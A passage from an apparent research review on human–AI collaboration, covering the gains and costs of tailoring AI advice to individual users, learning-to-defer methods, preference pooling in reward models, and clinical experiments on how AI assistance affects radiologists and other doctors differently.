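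Their alternative is to regulate the human and the machine as one system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Regulators would examine the technology's design, how people behave when they use it, and the organisation around them. This fits the critics' case for context-sensitive design better than any rule about the overseer alone, because a rule for a particular kind of system can reflect who runs it and under what conditions.

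Specifying the whole system makes rules less general. Train drivers and reactor operators work in a few well-understood settings, under regulators who know the industry, and they train for a specific machine. The AI Act has to cover a lender's credit model and a school's admissions software in the same few paragraphs. Crootof and colleagues argue from legal cases and engineering experience. They have no direct comparison showing that a regulator who specified the whole system for each of these uses would get better decisions than one who asked for a competent human and left the rest to the deployer.

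## Formal models of what tailoring gains and costs

Tailoring helps only when different users do best with different designs. Users can differ a great deal without meeting this condition. For example, if experts outperform trainees with every design, but both groups do best with the same one, then that design is right for everybody.

To put this exactly, write u_i(a) for how well user i does with design a, measured for example by the percentage of diagnoses the user gets right. E stands for the average over users, and max_a for the best of the available designs. The most that tailoring can gain is then:

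E[max_a u_i(a)] − max_a E[u_i(a)]

The left-hand term is the average result when each user gets the design that is best for them. The right-hand term is the average result when all users get the same design, chosen to make that average as high as possible. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one design is best for everyone.

### Assertive and suggestive advice

Suppose that software for reading scans can word its advice assertively ("this is a fracture") or suggestively ("consider a fracture"). Half the users are trainees and half are experts. The accuracy figures are invented.

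| | Assertive advice | Suggestive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 84% | 78% |
| Experts | 80% | 88% |
| Average | 82% | 83% |

A hospital that has to choose one style should choose suggestive advice, which gives an average of 83%. Giving each group its better style would raise the average to 86%, so tailoring can gain at most three points. The experts' higher overall performance does not affect this gain, which would still be three points if every expert scored five points higher with both styles.

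Tailoring also requires the software to tell trainees from experts. If it sorts each user correctly with probability p, a trainee averages 84p + 78(1 − p), which is 78 + 6p, and an expert averages 88p + 80(1 − p), which is 80 + 8p. The overall average is 79 + 7p, which beats the untailored average of 83 only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Sorting by coin toss gives 82.5%, slightly worse than not tailoring. Sorting that is right 80% of the time gives 84.6%, which achieves only about half of the possible gain.

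The average also hides who gains and who loses. At p = 60%, the hospital's overall figure rises only slightly, to 83.2%, but the trainees improve from 78% to 81.6% while the experts fall from 88% to 84.8%. An expert could reasonably object to the new system despite the overall improvement.

The break-even point depends on the mix of users. If four in five are experts, suggestive advice for everyone averages 86% and perfect tailoring only 87.2%, so the software has to sort users correctly about 84% of the time just to match suggestive advice for everyone. A more careful rule avoids much of this problem by keeping suggestive advice as the default and switching only for people who are probably trainees. Switching gains six points if the person is a trainee and loses eight if the person is an expert, so it helps on average when the probability of a trainee is above 8/14, which is 4/7 again. As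 long as the software's probabilities are accurate, this rule can't lower the average, and it would rarely switch in a hospital full of experts.

In a configurable system, p is the proportion of people who choose the setting that serves them best. It could be high or low. Some experts will prefer assertive advice because it is quicker to read, even though they will do worse with it.

Suppose now that the trainees differ. Half score 90% with assertive advice and 72% with suggestive advice, while the other half score 78% and 84%. The trainees' averages are still 84% and 78%, so a system that sorts by seniority gives all of them assertive advice. The second half then score six points lower than they would with suggestive advice, even though the software has labelled them correctly, which illustrates the stereotyping objection. Tailoring to each individual would raise the overall average to 87.5%,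 a gain of 4.5 points, whereas tailoring by seniority gains only three. How much of the possible gain a label achieves in practice depends on whether it predicts who benefits, and only experiments can show whether seniority does.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, uses the same kind of comparison to choose who should decide a case. A classifier proposes an answer, and another component, called the rejector, either keeps the answer or passes the case to a person. The final answer comes from the classifier in some cases and from a person in others, so the arrangement is neither purely human-in-the-loop nor purely AI-in-the-loop.

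Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the most accurate rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. They also found a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, by treating "defer" as one more label the software can choose. Joint training lets a small classifier concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. In one experiment with 2,000 training images, their system was right 70% of the time, against 62% for a method that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's. The expert was simulated, and recognised five of the ten kinds of image perfectly but guessed at the rest.

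Mozannar and Sontag's mathematics assumes one expert. In another test, they had labels from fifty people for each image and sampled from them at random to simulate "an average human annotator", who matched no actual person in the data. This is harmless for testing an algorithm, but a system used in a hospital would work with individual readers, who differ from the average.

Suppose a model is 78% accurate on a certain kind of scan, reader A is 90% accurate, reader B is 70% accurate, and each reader works half the shifts. The readers average 80%, which is better than the model, so a system built around the average reader always defers to whoever is on duty and is 80% accurate overall. A system that knows who is on duty defers to A but uses the model's answer for B's cases, which raises overall accuracy to 84%. The four-point gain is another instance of the tailoring formula, with "defer" and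 "don't defer" as the two designs.

The loss is largest when the model is about as good as the average reader, reaching five points at a model accuracy of 80%. It disappears when the model is worse or better than both readers, because the right decision is then the same for A and B. A system that tries to tell the readers apart has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat always deferring.

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, built systems that adjust to whoever is available. They object that earlier methods would require a hospital to have a new system each time one doctor took over from another. Their system uses a small set of decisions by the person on duty, which a radiologist might supply by diagnosing a few old cases before a shift. It gives more weight to past decisions on cases like the current one, so someone who performs poorly overall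 can still receive the cases they are good at.

Tailor and colleagues compared the adaptive system with one that modelled the average expert, in a simulation with three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The classifier did no better than chance on one group of cases. The average-expert system used the same rule for passing on cases whichever expert was available, so it sent too many to the worst expert and too few to the best. The adaptive system sent none to the worst expert and the whole difficult group to the best. On photographs, traffic signs and images of skin lesions, the adaptive system's advantage was largest when the experts had separate specialities and shrank as they became more alike, as the formula predicts.

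The adaptive system needed 50 example decisions per expert for the photographs and traffic signs and 140 for the skin lesions, all on cases with known correct answers. Given no examples, it handled nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this safe because the system has no information about the expert, but it is safe only if the classifier is good at those cases. The system would also send almost no cases to a newly hired specialist.

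Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tried to reduce these demands. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, used as few as two labelled examples per class from each expert, and used a model to predict how that expert would do on everything else. As the number of examples grew, deferral quickly approached the quality of a system trained on the experts' complete records. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) removes the need to train the deferral rule. When the classifier is uncertain between several labels, the method sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. It used up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than learned methods.

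Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* that the population method works poorly for experts who are unlike anyone in the training data. Their system keeps a tally for each expert and each class. If an expert has been right on t out of n melanomas, it estimates the expert's accuracy on melanomas as (t + 1)/(n + 2) and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Nine right out of ten gives 83%, but one out of one gives only 67%, because a single success is weak evidence. On medical images, they report a relative improvement of up to 28% with unfamiliar experts. A 2026 successor, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, also tested the approach with labels from real human annotators.

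The pool of available experts can also change as cases arrive. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave the first method for this setting and proved that its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the shortfall per case shrinks towards zero.

Adding experts can still make a system worse, even though in principle the system could ignore them. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added simulated specialists in dog breeds to an image classifier. Each specialist knew five breeds well, yet the whole system became less accurate. The usual training method treats every expert as an extra label that competes with the real ones. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 90%, its nearest rival has 10%, and every expert is 80% accurate. With one expert, training divides both figures by 1.8, which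 leaves a margin of 44 points. With ten experts, it divides them by 9, which leaves only nine points, so the classifier has more trouble learning which label is right. Liu and colleagues largely fix this by counting only one expert for each training example, the one the model scores highest among those who got it right.

This literature takes differences between people seriously, which answers the criticism that human-in-the-loop research treats everyone as an interchangeable oracle. But most of the people in its studies are simulated, with fixed skills that a programmer chose. Real readers get tired, and a reader who now receives only the hard cases may become slower, better or bored. Crootof and colleagues point out that people change when they work with machines, and the deferral rule has no term for that change.

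Deferral can also affect people who never use the system. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of about 25,000 tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, while the simulated moderator's was three points higher. When they used confidence scores to give each decision to whichever of the two seemed more reliable, the gap rose to 45 points.

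### What happens when people's preferences are pooled

In learning to defer, someone can check whether an answer was right, but chatbot training often has to rely on which answer people like. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses reward models that learn to score answers from raters' choices between pairs. OpenAI built some of these models partly from its users' ratings. Under the usual formula, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted share of raters who choose it is 73%.

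The reward model's input normally doesn't include who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the rating but is missing from the model's input. They proved that with enough data the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative.

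Suppose 60% of raters are experts, who like a terse answer best, a short explanation next and a long tutorial least. The other 40% are beginners, who like the short explanation best, then the tutorial, then the terse answer. The terse answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 60%. The short explanation gets 40% against the terse answer and 100% against the tutorial, so its average is 70%. The chatbot learns to give everyone the short explanation, although most people would rather have the terse answer.

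*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this result to the impression that chatbots give "the safe average". The blandness may come partly from the arithmetic of training, not only from a company's caution. If everyone has to get the same answer, the short explanation is a sensible compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice. Giving everyone that answer is wasteful when the chatbot could easily tell a beginner from an expert.

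Pooling causes a more serious problem when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total, and each loses one unit of benefit in wasted time while each low-income student gains ten, telling everyone about the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour answers that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

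Pooled training ranks answers by average benefit under some conditions, chiefly that people disagree about every answer in the same way and to the same extent. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A choice shows which answer somebody prefers but not by how much, so the choice of a student who is mildly bored by the grant counts as much as that of a student who can't afford college without it.

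Raters may also have a reason to lie. In the terse-answer example, the experts could pretend to like the short explanation least, which would lower its average from 70% to 40% and let the terse answer win with 60%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying under this rule, but most companies would be reluctant to explain it to their customers.

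Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a more modest remedy: have the model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates to the developer that people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The model explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves separately, so it did detect the conflict. They then judged answers by the bottom of the predicted range, which penalises any answer that some raters would hate. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, one version of the method scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary training. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two points lower.

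That experiment mixed two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of user. A wide range of scores shows that raters disagree but not who they are, so a chatbot can't use it to work out which students need to hear about the grant.

Researchers have since gone in two directions. One is to estimate the average preference more accurately. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recovers the population's average preference without identifying the groups within it, given some assumptions about how preferences vary. With such a method, the college chatbot might mention the grant, but it would mention it to everybody.

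Others want different answers for different people, an approach often called pluralistic alignment. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal case with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type prefers a different answer, getting a benefit of 1 from it and 0 from the other. Any policy that does not depend on the user's type averages 1/2, while one that gives each type its favourite answer averages 1. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per user and allows overlapping groups, so a user can be both a beginner and a nurse. For every group on a list fixed in advance, it guarantees a result close to the best that such comparisons allow.

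They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they calculated the ratio of the result under the best single policy for that group to the result the group actually got. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with a standard method that ignores groups and 1.08 with theirs, so that group went from getting roughly 78% of its best result to roughly 93%.

The guarantee has limits that apply to tailoring in general. If what the system can observe about users is unrelated to their preferences, grouping them doesn't help. Small groups require more raters overall, because precision depends on the number of raters in the group. For the same precision, a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many raters overall as one that makes up 10%. Members of a group also still disagree. Brodkey and colleagues measure this disagreement by applying the formula for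 the gain from tailoring within the group, and their guarantee is strongest when members share a favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that pluralistic methods change who votes together but don't by themselves fix the voting rule's faults. For example, the college chatbot could have a group for "students in Ohio" and still neglect the poor students among them.

### Objections to personalisation

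The formula assumes that u_i(a) measures something worth increasing. If a company measures u by how much people like the software or how often they use it, the highest-scoring design for each user may be the one that agrees with them.

Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *A caution against customized AI in healthcare*, makes this objection at length. Makers of medical software have found that doctors trust a tool more when it fits their preferences, so they now offer tools that learn how a particular radiologist prioritises cases or which sources a particular physician likes to read. Doctors may use such tools more, and diagnosis may improve as a result. But they may also miss critical information if the variables they like to see are not the ones that best predict the course of a disease. Software that writes up a doctor's notes can also learn the doctor's biases and put them in the patient's record,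 where the next doctor will read them.

Kostick-Quenet distinguishes using customisation to discover verifiable facts from using it to make information more palatable, and does not reject all of it. The proposed safeguards are limits on how far a medical tool may accommodate its user, regular audits of the effect on decisions and health, and "constructive friction", features that make people stop and consider another view. The argument is based on an analogy with social media. Kostick-Quenet reports no cases of patients harmed by a customised tool, and concedes that nobody yet knows what harm this kind of filtering does in generative AI.

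Its strongest point, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that a doctor's preference and a doctor's accuracy are different quantities, and a system that learns from clicks can measure only preference. In the example of the scans, tailoring to accuracy gives experts suggestive advice. If they all prefer assertive advice, tailoring to preference gives them that instead, and their accuracy drops from 88% to 80%. This is an argument for measuring accuracy, not for treating all doctors alike. Measuring accuracy requires finding out the correct diagnosis in a large number of cases, which takes far more work than counting clicks.

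If the system needs 140 examples from each doctor, a department of ten dermatologists would have to diagnose 1,400 old cases before it could adapt to them, and would have to repeat some of the work as their skills changed. The data would also record what each doctor gets wrong. An employer might want to see that record, and a doctor who expects this may not diagnose the old cases in the usual way.

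Tailoring quickly gets harder to validate as the gain shrinks. To confirm that perfect tailoring raises accuracy from 83% to 86%, a trial would need about 2,300 decisions with the tailored system and as many with the single design, by the usual statistical standards and if each decision is independent. If the software sorts people correctly only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 1.6 points and the trial needs about 8,300 decisions on each side. The real numbers would be higher because many decisions come from the same few doctors and so aren't independent. A hospital could easily adopt tailoring and never find out whether it works or does slight harm.

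A system that keeps learning from its user is also harder to test, because it may have changed by the time the test is finished. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that current audits tend to rely on fixed, simulated tests and define harm for broad groups, so they can miss harm that builds up over many conversations and depends on how a particular person interprets them. It recommends that auditors involve users and examine the interactions themselves. This would probably catch problems that a standard test misses, but an auditor can read only a limited number of conversation histories, and results from one person's version of the system may not apply to anyone else's.

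Users of a tailored system may also stop seeing the same information. Two doctors discussing a patient usually assume that the software showed them both the same warnings. If the software hid a warning from the senior doctor because experts tend to dismiss it, the junior doctor may take the senior's silence to mean that they saw the warning and judged it unimportant. This risk is greatest at handover, and measuring each user's performance separately would miss it, because each doctor may be doing well with the information on their own screen.

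How serious this is depends on what the software varies between users. It can word a finding, such as a fracture, assertively for a trainee and suggestively for an expert, and both will still know about it. Leaving the finding off one user's screen is more serious, because that user may miss it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a similar argument about chatbots. It accepts the complaint that training towards a single target averages away real disagreement, but argues that developers should fix a non-negotiable minimum before they accommodate anyone's preferences, and admits that this rules out many preferences people actually have. For a hospital, the minimum could be a list of findings shown to every user, whatever the software has learned about them, though each item will interrupt some experts who didn't need it.

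## Experiments on whether the same AI affects users differently

A hospital that adapts its software to seniority or skill assumes that seniority or skill predicts who benefits. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving the same AI to different kinds of doctors and measuring how much each doctor improved. Statisticians call an effect heterogeneous when it differs between people.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues ran the most careful test, published in Nature Medicine in 2024 as *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients in Stanford's health system. They gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, a broken rib or any abnormality. In half of the readings, they could also see the probabilities from an AI model called CheXpert. The 107 radiologists from companies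 that read scans remotely saw each case once. The other 33, from a health system in Vietnam, read each case four times, with and without the AI and with and without the patient's history, in sessions two weeks apart.

Yu and colleagues treated the average answer of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. If those five averaged 95 and a participant said 80, the participant's error was 15 points. The effect of the AI on a participant is their average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

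### How much the effect varied

The AI's average effect across all 15 findings ranged from −1.295 points for the radiologist it harmed most to 1.440 for the one it helped most. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was wider, from −8.914 to 5.563. The averages across all findings are small partly because many of the findings are rare. Most radiologists correctly estimate the probability of a rare finding as close to zero with or without the AI, so it has little room to change their estimates.

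Chance alone would produce some spread, since most radiologists read only 30 cases in each condition. Yu and colleagues therefore moved each radiologist's result towards the group average, and moved the noisiest results furthest. If the uncertainty in one radiologist's result is as large as the estimated real spread among radiologists, the adjusted figure is halfway between that result and the average. The ranges above include this adjustment.

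With the AI, average error fell by 0.472 points among the half of the radiologists who benefited most and rose by 0.357 points among the other half. Giving the AI to everybody would therefore reduce the overall average error by about 0.06 points, while giving it only to the first half would reduce it by about 0.24. Tailoring could thus reduce the error by roughly a further 0.18 points if a hospital knew in advance who would benefit. This is a modest improvement, since unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, though it would presumably be larger for judging whether an X-ray is abnormal.

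Whether the AI harmed anybody also depends on the measure. Averaged across the findings, its effect on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader catches, ranged from a gain of 1.9 percentage points to one of 11.8. Its effect on specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader clears, ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. A hospital worried mainly about missed disease could reasonably give this AI to everyone.

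### Who gained from the AI

Yu and colleagues tried to predict each radiologist's gain from whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. They fitted a model on half of the radiologists, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.070 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.091. Overall, none of the three facts predicted the gain on its own either. Sorting the radiologists this way was no better than chance, which is below the 57% accuracy that tailoring needed in the invented example of assertive and suggestive advice.

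The confidence intervals for both groups run from about −0.2 to 0.4, so by a rough calculation the study could have missed a moderate but real difference of about 0.4 points between them. That is about half the 0.83-point gap between the radiologists who gained most and the rest.

Years of experience are only a stand-in for skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, as a radiologist's error without the AI. Weaker radiologists appear to gain more from the AI in a simple analysis of the data, but only because of a statistical effect called regression to the mean.

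### Regression to the mean

Suppose that 100 radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10 points, and that the AI makes no difference to any of them. Each reads 30 cases without it, and by luck some average 8 points of error and others 12. That luck doesn't carry over when they read with the AI, so both groups then average about 10. The radiologists who averaged 12 appear to have improved by two points with the AI, and those who averaged 8 appear to have got worse by two. Someone who plots the gain against unaided error could wrongly conclude that the AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones.

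It is a mistake to use the same unaided score to measure both a radiologist's skill and their gain from AI. The gain is unaided error minus aided error, so bad luck in the unaided readings makes the radiologist look less skilled and makes the gain look bigger.

To see how large the false link can be, write Var(u) for the real variation in unaided error between radiologists and Var(e) for the variation due to luck. If skill has no bearing on the gain, a line fitted to the data should have a slope of zero. Its slope will instead be:

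Var(e) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

In the example, Var(u) is zero, so the slope is 1, and each extra point of unaided error seems to bring an extra point of benefit. If Var(e) is half of Var(u), the slope is a third. Yu and colleagues deliberately ran the faulty analysis and got a slope of 0.309, which was easily statistically significant.

Their solution, split sampling, measures skill on some cases and the gain on others. They set one case aside, averaged the radiologist's unaided error on all the other cases, and tested whether that average predicted the gain on the case they had set aside, repeating this for every case. Luck on the other cases doesn't affect the one set aside, so this removes the false link between skill and gain. The slope was still slightly positive, but no longer distinguishable from zero. The table gives the average gain for five groups of radiologists under both methods.

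| Unaided error | Gain, same cases used twice | Gain, split sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

The faulty method makes the best radiologists seem to lose more than a point, and a hospital relying on this result might well have taken the AI away from them. With split sampling, the best and worst groups both lose a little, but neither loss is clearly different from zero.

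Split sampling can leave only a few dozen cases for scoring each radiologist's skill, which makes the score noisy and flattens any real slope. Yu and colleagues corrected for this separately. They also checked each finding, and weaker radiologists seemed to gain more on three of them, including whether the X-ray was abnormal, but none of these results remained statistically significant after a correction for running 15 tests. Skill may therefore matter for some findings, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on. Unaided skill did reliably predict accuracy with the AI. The group that was most accurate without the AI had an average error of 8.0 points with it, compared with 14.9 for the least accurate group, so the AI did not even out the differences between them.

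### The AI's own mistakes

The size of the AI's error did predict its effect. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.68 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The AI's overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

The pattern reversed for pneumonia and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where less accurate AI answers went with better results, and a second measure of accuracy showed no clear trend overall. Yu and colleagues also warn that these were real errors by the AI, so the X-rays it got wrong may have been unusual in other ways. Still, the radiologists evidently could not consistently spot the bad answers. Yu and colleagues call for both individualised approaches and better models, but their results make a stronger case for better models.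 A hospital can buy a more accurate model without knowing anything about its staff, but to tailor the AI it needs a predictor that they looked for and did not find.

### Earlier studies that found differences by experience

Several earlier experiments found that beginners gain more from AI, or that it misleads them more. Regression to the mean does not explain why most of these experiments disagree with Yu and colleagues. That error arises only when researchers sort people by the same unaided answers they use to calculate the gain. If they sort people by years of practice, certificates or specialty, luck in the test can't influence who goes into which group.

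*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help. About half were certified dermatologists, and the rest included trainees and general practitioners. When the AI listed its probabilities for seven possible diagnoses, participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The gain was smaller for people with more years of experience. Tschandl and colleagues also used the speed of a person's first answer as a sign of confidence. Experts who seemed confident did not improve, while those who seemed unsure improved by 13.4 percentage points.

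The researchers grouped people by years of experience with the dermatoscope, the magnifier dermatologists use to examine skin, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. But the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18), which means experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in gains between people. A system that tailored its help to years of experience would get most of the individual differences wrong.

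That result is closer to Yu and colleagues' than it first appears. The studies also differed in their range of participants, since everyone in the X-ray study was a radiologist, whereas people in the skin study had anywhere from under a year to more than ten years of dermatoscopy experience. Experience could easily explain why AI affects a general practitioner and a dermatologist differently without explaining differences among radiologists. Reviews of skin cancer research support this reading. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), which combined 12 studies, found the largest gains among doctors who were not dermatologists.

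Part of the reason may be that experts have less room to improve. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) cites this as a limitation, because its radiologists were already right about most cases. But lack of room can't explain the whole difference. In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of reviews, AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% and expert dermatologists' from 84.2% to 86.3%, which eliminated 79% of the generalists' misses but only 13% of the experts'. Some of the generalists' gain came from calling more lesions cancerous, which also raised more false alarms and lowered their specificity by 6.3 points.

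Two other often-cited experiments study overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Neither can show who gains from AI, because they included no readings done without AI for comparison.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine doctors eight chest X-rays each, with written advice that was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the advice, though some participants thought it came from an AI. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues call these participants "susceptible" and those who got both cases right "critical". None of the personal characteristics they recorded predicted who was susceptible.

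There may have been little individual difference to predict. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled by each piece of wrong advice, 25% would be misled both times and 25% neither time by chance alone. The actual figures were 28% and 28%. Two cases per person are too few to show that some radiologists are more easily misled than others. There is stronger evidence for the difference between radiologists and other doctors, because it comes from more than a hundred people in each group.

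In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience did about equally well, from 79.7% correct for the inexperienced to 82.3% for the very experienced. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were right only 19.8% of the time, and the very experienced 45.5%.

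These figures imply that the difference between beginners and experts depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, the very experienced are about 9.5 points ahead. If 5% were wrong and people reacted the same way, their lead would be less than four points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

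The AI's error rate may also help reconcile this with the X-ray study. In that study, the AI's answer was off by more than 80 points in only 371 readings and within 20 points in more than 176,000. Even if experienced radiologists resist bad advice much better, it was so rare that this would barely affect their average. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) again found that false alarms mislead beginners more. Inexperienced readers gave healthy scans a clean result 63.3% of the time without the AI, but only 23.3% of the time when it wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The study had only nine readers, though, so one stubborn or trusting person could change a group's result considerably.

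Studies that sort readers by measured ability are more exposed to regression to the mean. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports gains of 17%, 12% and 6% for clinicians of low, medium and high competency. If competency means the score on the same unaided test, some of the difference between these gains is due to luck. The same problem may also affect an older re-analysis of mammogram readings, described in *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*. Computer prompts slightly helped the 44 least discriminating readers find easy cancers, but lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on difficult ones. Top scorers tend to have had good luck, so these six readers' scores would probably have fallen somewhat on a second test even without the prompts.

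### Fractures: the gain and the final result

*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent summary of results by seniority, pooled 17 studies. With AI, doctors' sensitivity rose from 73% to 87%, while their specificity stayed at about 95%. Sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points for junior doctors and 10 for senior doctors.

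Zhang and colleagues counted doctors as senior if they were board-certified or had more than five years of practice, so regression to the mean is not a worry. The size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% interval for juniors runs from 14 to 28 points, and for seniors from −2 to 23. Zhang and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but a simple calculation from these intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives a probability of about 13% that chance alone would produce a gap this large, above the usual threshold of 5%. In many of the studies, half of the test images showed a fracture, far more than a doctor would see in ordinary work.

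Although juniors gained more, they still ended up less accurate. After allowing for the type of scan, Zhang and colleagues found that juniors with AI performed significantly worse than seniors with AI. The two results are compatible. If a junior goes from 60% to 81% and a senior from 80% to 90%, the junior has gained more and is still nine points behind. (These four figures are invented.)

A hospital needs the gain and the final accuracy for different decisions. If it has only a few licences for the software, it can use the gain to decide which doctors should have them. If it is deciding whether a junior can read X-rays alone at night, the junior's final accuracy is what matters, because a junior who improves a lot with the software can still miss fractures. Press reports that AI "levels the playing field" tend to rely on the gain, which can be large even when the remaining gap is too wide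 for a junior to work unsupervised.

In the pooled estimates, both juniors and seniors did better with AI than without it. If those are the only two options, AI is the better choice for both groups, so neither number is evidence that they need different software.

### One copilot, two ways of using it

Measuring only accuracy can miss differences in how people work. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded what clinicians did on screen. Their system, AICare, predicts the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it, compares the patient with others, and adds a written recommendation from a language model.

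Sixteen clinicians at three Chinese hospital sites each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Some used AICare first and others second. The clinicians found the work less demanding with AICare and felt more confident in their answers. Their speed did not change significantly.

Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings for nine seniors and three juniors. The seniors hovered over points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, and moved about four times as often between the patient's history and current state. The seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it, while the juniors were about a third faster, though neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts use the tool for "adversarial verification", testing its logic against the data, and that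 juniors use it as a "cognitive scaffold" to organise their thinking. In interviews, a resident described starting with the overall risk curve to judge the patient's prospects, while a chief physician examined the cluttered charts to check the system's reasoning against her own.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the terms suggest. Someone who hovers over a chart may be checking it or may find it hard to read. More seriously, Zhu and colleagues define "juniors" as clinicians with five years' experience or less, but their list of participants shows that at most two of the people with recordings fit that definition. The others they counted as junior were probably nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience. The contrast may therefore be between doctors and nurses, who have different responsibilities for a prognosis, rather than between experts and beginners.

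The accuracy results cover only eight people from one hospital. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% for the five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% for the three juniors. Each person did five cases in each condition, so the juniors' drop was only two answers, from 11 right out of 15 to 9. Neither group's change was statistically significant, nor was the overall rise from 62.5% to 72.5%.

Everyone in this study used the same interface. If Zhu and colleagues are right about the two strategies, that interface supported both, because it offered a summary for people who wanted a quick view and the underlying data for those who wanted to check. That would count in favour of a single flexible design.

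### Trials with language models

Randomised trials have also begun to test chatbots with doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary references such as Google and medical databases.

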